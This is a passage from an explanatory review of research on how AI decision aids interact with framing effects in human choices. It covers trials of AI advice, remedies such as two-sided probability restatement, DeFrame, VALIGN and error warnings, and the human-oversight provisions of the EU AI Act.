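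None of this work tested gain and loss framing. A tendency to say "more sad" is a shift in one direction, while a framing effect is a difference in how people respond to two descriptions of the same choice. An AI that moved everyone 6 points towards the sure programme under both wordings would bias people without changing the framing effect.

A later study shows that advice can amplify or reverse a bias, depending on which way the advice leans. Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, asked 782 people in four experiments to choose character traits for strangers from photographs, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes removed the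 bias and in effect reversed it, though this influence was weaker without an explanation written by GPT-3.5. This supports the idea that biased advice makes people biased, but the researchers decided which way the advice leaned. A real chatbot that responds to its user's wording could lean one way for one user and the opposite way for another.

### One frame for many people

A widely used AI can have large effects on a population even if it doesn't amplify framing effects in any individual. Suppose 10,000 lung-cancer patients respond to wording as McNeil's participants did, with 18% choosing radiation after reading survival figures and 44% after reading mortality figures. If 200 doctors see 50 patients each, and each doctor tosses a coin once to decide which figures to use, about 3,100 patients (31%) will choose radiation. The doctors' choices will partly offset each other, so the total will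 usually fall between 2,900 and 3,300.

If all 200 doctors use software with a single template, the total will be about 1,800 or 4,400, depending on the template. The framing effect on patients is still 26 points, but doctors no longer use different framings that offset each other.

Doctors don't choose a frame at random, and if most of them already quote survival rates, a template that does the same will change little. A chatbot that follows its users' wording also leaves much of the variation in place, because different patients ask in different ways. The risk of uniformity is greatest when software writes the description itself, as in a standard report or an automatic summary. Similarly, Glickman and Sharot suggest that even a temporary bias could matter at the scale of Stable Diffusion, which had an estimated 10 million users.

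### Experiments with and without AI

The full design is familiar from research on human advice, such as Druckman's test of party endorsements in the disease problem.

For AI, the closest experiment is BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), from the British consultancy also known as the Behavioural Insights Team. It has two versions of each problem, groups with and without an LLM, and 3,793 adults from Britain and the United States, but it tests other biases. One group had no AI. Another could choose to consult an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a "shown" group had to send it at least one message before answering. These are the differences between the two versions of each problem:

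| Decision | What differed between the versions | Gap without AI | Gap in the "shown" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a hotel room or move to a better, free one | Already paid $300, or only $30 | 29 points | 16 points |
| Choose a route to the airport | Last trip on the better route went well or badly | 32 points | 10 points |
| Estimate daily births in the United States | Random number seen first: 100 or 50,000 | 24,000 births | 2,000 births |
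| Choose a magazine subscription | A plainly inferior third offer, present or absent | No effect in the expected direction | Larger |

The AI reduced three of the biases. For the hotel room, it recommended the free room whatever people had already paid. In the simple model, the AI's own effect is therefore about zero, and a fall in people's effect from 29 points to 16 would mean that about 45% of them followed it. Making the AI available was not enough for this decision, since the group that could choose whether to consult it showed no significant reduction.

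The magazine problem had the opposite result, and BIT's own trials of the assistant suggest why. When there were two offers, the assistant could warn that the expensive one was making the cheap one look good, which pushed people towards the cheap one. When the inferior offer was included, the assistant could identify it as a decoy and still recommend the expensive subscription. The advice depended more on the version of the problem than people's unaided choices did, which is the condition for amplification in the simple model.

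Dropout weakens the comparison. Of those who started, 94% finished in the group without AI but only 70% in the "shown" group, perhaps because people got impatient waiting for the assistant. If those who left were more biased, the AI would seem to help even if it had no effect. A rough calculation suggests that dropout can't fully explain the results. The extra people who left would need to have had a gap of about 67 points to account for the hotel result, and about 96 points, close to the maximum possible, to account for the airport result.

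The benefits also seem to have ended when the advice did. BIT later gave everyone new problems about sunk costs and decoys without any AI, and found no significant differences between the groups.

These problems don't test description invariance because they are not equivalent descriptions of the same facts. In the hotel problem, for example, someone who had paid only $30 still owed $270 on the day, which is a real reason to be keener on the free room.

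*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026) is another completed trial, registered with 102 people in leadership roles, but Rønning has posted no results so far. All participants received the same version of the case and the same prewritten message in which the AI argued that abandoning a project would mean accepting a $90 million loss, so the trial can't compare frames or show whether AI advice amplifies their effects.

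BIT's design would need little change to test whether AI advice amplifies framing effects. If its "shown" group and its group without AI had both answered the disease problem, with half of each group reading it in terms of lives saved and half in terms of deaths, the groups would have been large enough to detect a change of about 13 points in the framing effect.

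## Ways to reduce framing effects in AI advice

In the simple model of advice, an aid amplifies a framing effect when it is more sensitive to the frame than its users are. Developers can make the aid less sensitive to the frame, or they can help users resist its mistakes. Researchers have tested both approaches by measuring how consistently models answer and how often people copy an AI's errors. None of these tests measured whether either approach reduces the framing effect in people who receive the advice.

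### Stating both probabilities

The remedy with the best results changes the user's question before the model reads it. Zhang and colleagues took questions from FrameBench-HPS, their set of decisions with gain and loss wordings, and replaced each one-sided probability with a two-sided restatement. They call this probability canonicalization. In slightly simplified wording, a question changes like this:

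- Before: "I'm thinking of putting $8,000 of my $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up. There's a 40% chance that it won't succeed. What should I do?"
- After: "I'm thinking of putting $8,000 of my $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up. There's a 60% chance that it will succeed and a 40% chance that it won't. What should I do?"

They compared this with a plain instruction, which told the model to identify both probabilities and to disregard whether the question put the outcome positively or negatively. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions about 32 scenarios. The table compares their answers to the gain and loss versions:

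| | Recommendation changed | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to ignore framing | 22.8% | 0.15 |
| Two-sided restatement | 6.7% | −0.01 |

The 6.7% is close to the rate at which the models' answers changed when the question was identical (7.1%), as expected, because restatement turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence. The method therefore keeps the advice from depending on which figure the user happened to type, but the result doesn't show that the models got better at handling frames. The instruction was a harder test because the two questions still differed, and it removed only a third of the changes.

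The restated sentence is also framed, because it mentions success before failure. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the opposite order, and they acknowledge that even the "neutral" questions in their benchmark name only the good outcome. A developer has to put one outcome first, and if the order affects models' answers, the advice to every user will lean the same way.

Restating a real question is also harder than restating one from a template. If a user writes that a drug has a 30% chance of causing side effects, the equivalent statement is that it has a 70% chance of causing none, not a 70% chance of recovery. Software that confused the two would give the model false information, which is worse than a one-sided frame.

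Presenting both frames also makes text longer. Comparing surgery with radiation at three points in time takes six survival figures, or twelve figures if deaths are included. The extra length seems minor when a chatbot's question contains one probability, but a patient may skim a leaflet full of paired figures.

Showing people both sides reduces framing effects but does not eliminate them, as DeKay found with full descriptions. An AI aid that gave both sides in its answers might help its users in a similar way, but Zhang and colleagues restated only the questions and did not test this.

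### DeFrame

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, get the model to produce the opposite wording itself. Their method addresses positive and negative questions about social groups, not gains and losses. A model might reject the claim that men are more rational than women, for example, but accept that women are more emotional than men. (These claims aren't strictly equivalent, since a person can be both rational and emotional.)

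The method has four steps, each of which requires a separate call to the model:

1. The model answers the question as it normally would.
2. It works out whether the question has a positive or negative wording, and rewrites it the other way.
3. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly.
4. It revises its first answer to follow the guideline.

The main test used BBQ, a collection of questions about stereotypes. Each question describes people from two groups but leaves out the facts needed to answer it, so the right answer is always "unknown". An invented example would be a story about two job applicants, one of them disabled, followed by either "Who did well?" or "Who did badly?" A bias score above zero means that the model's answers fit the stereotype, and a score below zero means that they go against it. Lim and colleagues define framing disparity as

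(bias under positive wording) − (bias under negative wording)

On questions about disability, the small model Llama 3.2 3B scored −13.3 under positive wording and 28.1 under negative wording, a disparity of −41.4. Averaging the two scores would have made the model look much fairer than it was.

Across eight models, DeFrame reduced framing disparity on BBQ by 92% and bias by 93% on average. But a model that answered "unknown" to every question would get a perfect score of zero on both measures, so these results don't show whether the models became fairer or just reluctant to answer. A model that is reluctant to answer is not much use to people whose questions do have answers.

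Lim and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. These are the sizes of the framing disparity for Llama 3.1 8B, ignoring the sign:

| Steps used | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Guideline and revision | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| All four steps | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

For disability and race, most of the improvement came from asking the model to revise its answer. Adding the opposite wording made a clear difference only for disability. This matters because four calls take longer and cost more than one. The main tests used fairly small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

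DeFrame would probably be excessive for gain and loss probabilities, since simple arithmetic can convert one into the other. It may be more useful where no formula gives the opposite wording, such as when someone asks whether to report a colleague or keep quiet.

### Adjusting the model's internal calculation

Hwang and colleagues proposed a method called VALIGN in May 2026, alongside their tests of how value-laden, short-term and vivid descriptions change a model's decisions. VALIGN aims to align those decisions with the model's own values by adjusting the calculation while the model processes the question, without retraining it.

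At each layer, an LLM represents the text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. To prepare, the researchers ask the model which values it uses to make decisions, and record the hidden state as a "value direction". They also measure how the hidden state moves when they make descriptions more vivid or change the time horizon, and find the four main directions of that movement. For each new decision, VALIGN then makes these changes:

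1. A standing instruction tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotion, and to let its core values guide it.
2. The software adds a multiple of the value direction to the hidden state.
3. It removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the four framing directions.

As a simplified example, suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 4), the value direction is (1, 0) and the only framing direction is (0, 1). Adding half of the value direction gives (3.5, 4), and removing the framing part leaves (3.5, 0). A more vivid description that raised the second number from 4 to 6 would give the same result. In a real model, the framing direction might also carry useful information, which would be removed too.

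Hwang and colleagues also tried a general instruction about values on its own. The table shows how often a new frame changed the decision, with the middle column calculated from the reductions they report:

| Model | No remedy | Values instruction alone | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

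VALIGN helped all three models, but for Qwen the instruction alone did nearly as well. It worked only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. When placed at the start or end of the user's message, it did little or made things worse.

When another instruction asked for an objective evaluation, decisions changed 51% to 53% of the time. With two options, the rate would be near 50% if the new answers were unrelated to the old ones. Hwang and colleagues note that such prompts also shift the model's ordinary answers, so the instruction may have changed its decisions generally without making it more sensitive to frames. This could be why the instruction seemed to backfire badly, while the one Zhang and colleagues used helped.

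VALIGN requires access to the model's hidden states. A hospital running an open model on its own computers has that access, but a company that rents a closed model over the internet normally doesn't.

A deeper problem is that the method ties the advice to the model's values, which the user may not share. A patient who cares most about the first year after treatment is not helped by a model that favours the fifth year however the question is worded. A model can also easily be consistent and still give bad advice. If it answered "no" to every question in FrameBench-HPS, its recommendation would never change, but it would advise people against treatments with an 80% chance of success.

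### Warnings about AI errors

Other remedies prepare the user instead of changing the model. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report three experiments on a fictitious disease. Participants decided whether each patient was ill by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendation on the screen, then 25 without it. The AI misclassified all 10 samples with one particular 60/40 mix of colours and classified the other 50 correctly.

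The first experiment involved 175 students and was itself a test of attribute framing. Some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some received neither figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. These are the error rates for the kind of sample that the AI got wrong (those for the second experiment are averages of two similar groups):

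| Experiment | Group | With the AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second | Warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | Warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" did better than those who read "80% correct", but the difference was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than students given no figure, and only in the second half of the aided stage. Oddly, the students who read "80% correct" later guessed that the AI had been wrong 35% of the time, compared with 27% among those who read "20% wrong".

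The general warning clearly reduced errors in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and added a control group that never used the AI. In that experiment, the warning made no significant difference while people were using the AI. After the AI was turned off, the warned group did about as well as the control group, while the unwarned group did significantly worse than the controls. Vicente and Matute interpret this as the warning protecting people from picking up the AI's bias, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which weakens the evidence for this.

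In the third experiment, the biggest difference was between people who had the AI and people who didn't. Across all 60 samples, people working alone made about two mistakes, while people with the AI made about four, whether or not they had read the warning. The task was easy enough that people working alone were right 97% of the time, compared with 83% for the AI, so most of its advice could only do harm. The AI did help with one kind of sample that people found harder, cutting their errors from 13% to 5% in the warned group and 3% in the unwarned group. So, at least in this experiment, the warning did little to stop people from using good advice.

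More than 80% of the people with the AI said they had noticed its errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. But knowing how often an adviser is wrong isn't enough to identify which answers to reject, and they still gave the wrong answer in about a third of the cases where the AI did.

### Deciding first and considering the opposite

A user can also record a decision before seeing the aid's advice. This should reduce anchoring, because the advice can't influence a judgement already made. But it doesn't reduce the effect of the frame in the original description, which the user has usually read before deciding.

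If deciding first makes people follow the aid less often, its effect on framing depends on the aid. Suppose the share of users who adopt the aid's recommendation falls from 40% to 20%, and that people have a framing effect of 24 points on their own. The simple model then gives these combined gaps, in percentage points:

| Aid | Its own gap | 40% follow it | 20% follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 46 | 35 |
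| Jev, original problem | 3 | 16 | 20 |

Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice would protect users from an aid whose advice changes with framing, but it would also reduce the benefit of an aid whose advice stays consistent. A warning that makes people trust every AI less has the same trade-off. Descriptive flags and evidence presented without a recommendation have a similar one, because they also leave more of the judgement to the user.

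The experimental evidence on deciding before seeing the AI's advice is indirect. Glickman and Sharot's participants decided first and still learned the AI's bias. In the medical exam study by Cheng and colleagues and the aircraft study by Kahn and colleagues, people also answered first, and few gave up a correct answer. But neither study had a group that saw the advice straight away, so answering first may not be the reason.

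Considering the opposite means looking for reasons why the other choice might be right. When a probability is framed only one way, a person can start by working out the missing figure. For example, someone who has read that 10% of patients die can work out that 90% survive and give a chatbot both numbers. This takes a few seconds and does by hand what Zhang and colleagues did to their questions.

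The person's own preference is less certain to become consistent, since Kahneman and Tversky's respondents kept their conflicting preferences even after rereading the disease problem. A patient whose preferences still conflict at least knows that the wording affects her, and can discuss what she values with her doctor instead of asking the chatbot again.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers to catch the mistakes of high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The amended text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly and override it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when a system gives information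 or recommendations for human decisions, as most decision aids in this field do.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI embedded in products, it is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

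Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't mention the wording of advice, the order of options or the choice of which facts to show. The duty to make output interpretable could perhaps support a demand for two-sided probabilities, but the text doesn't require them. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of automation bias.

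In Vicente and Matute's experiments, most participants noticed the AI's errors and many copied them anyway, which is another reason to doubt that awareness is enough. Awareness of automation bias helps even less against framing, because a doctor who checks a report of 10% mortality against the original study will find the figure correct.
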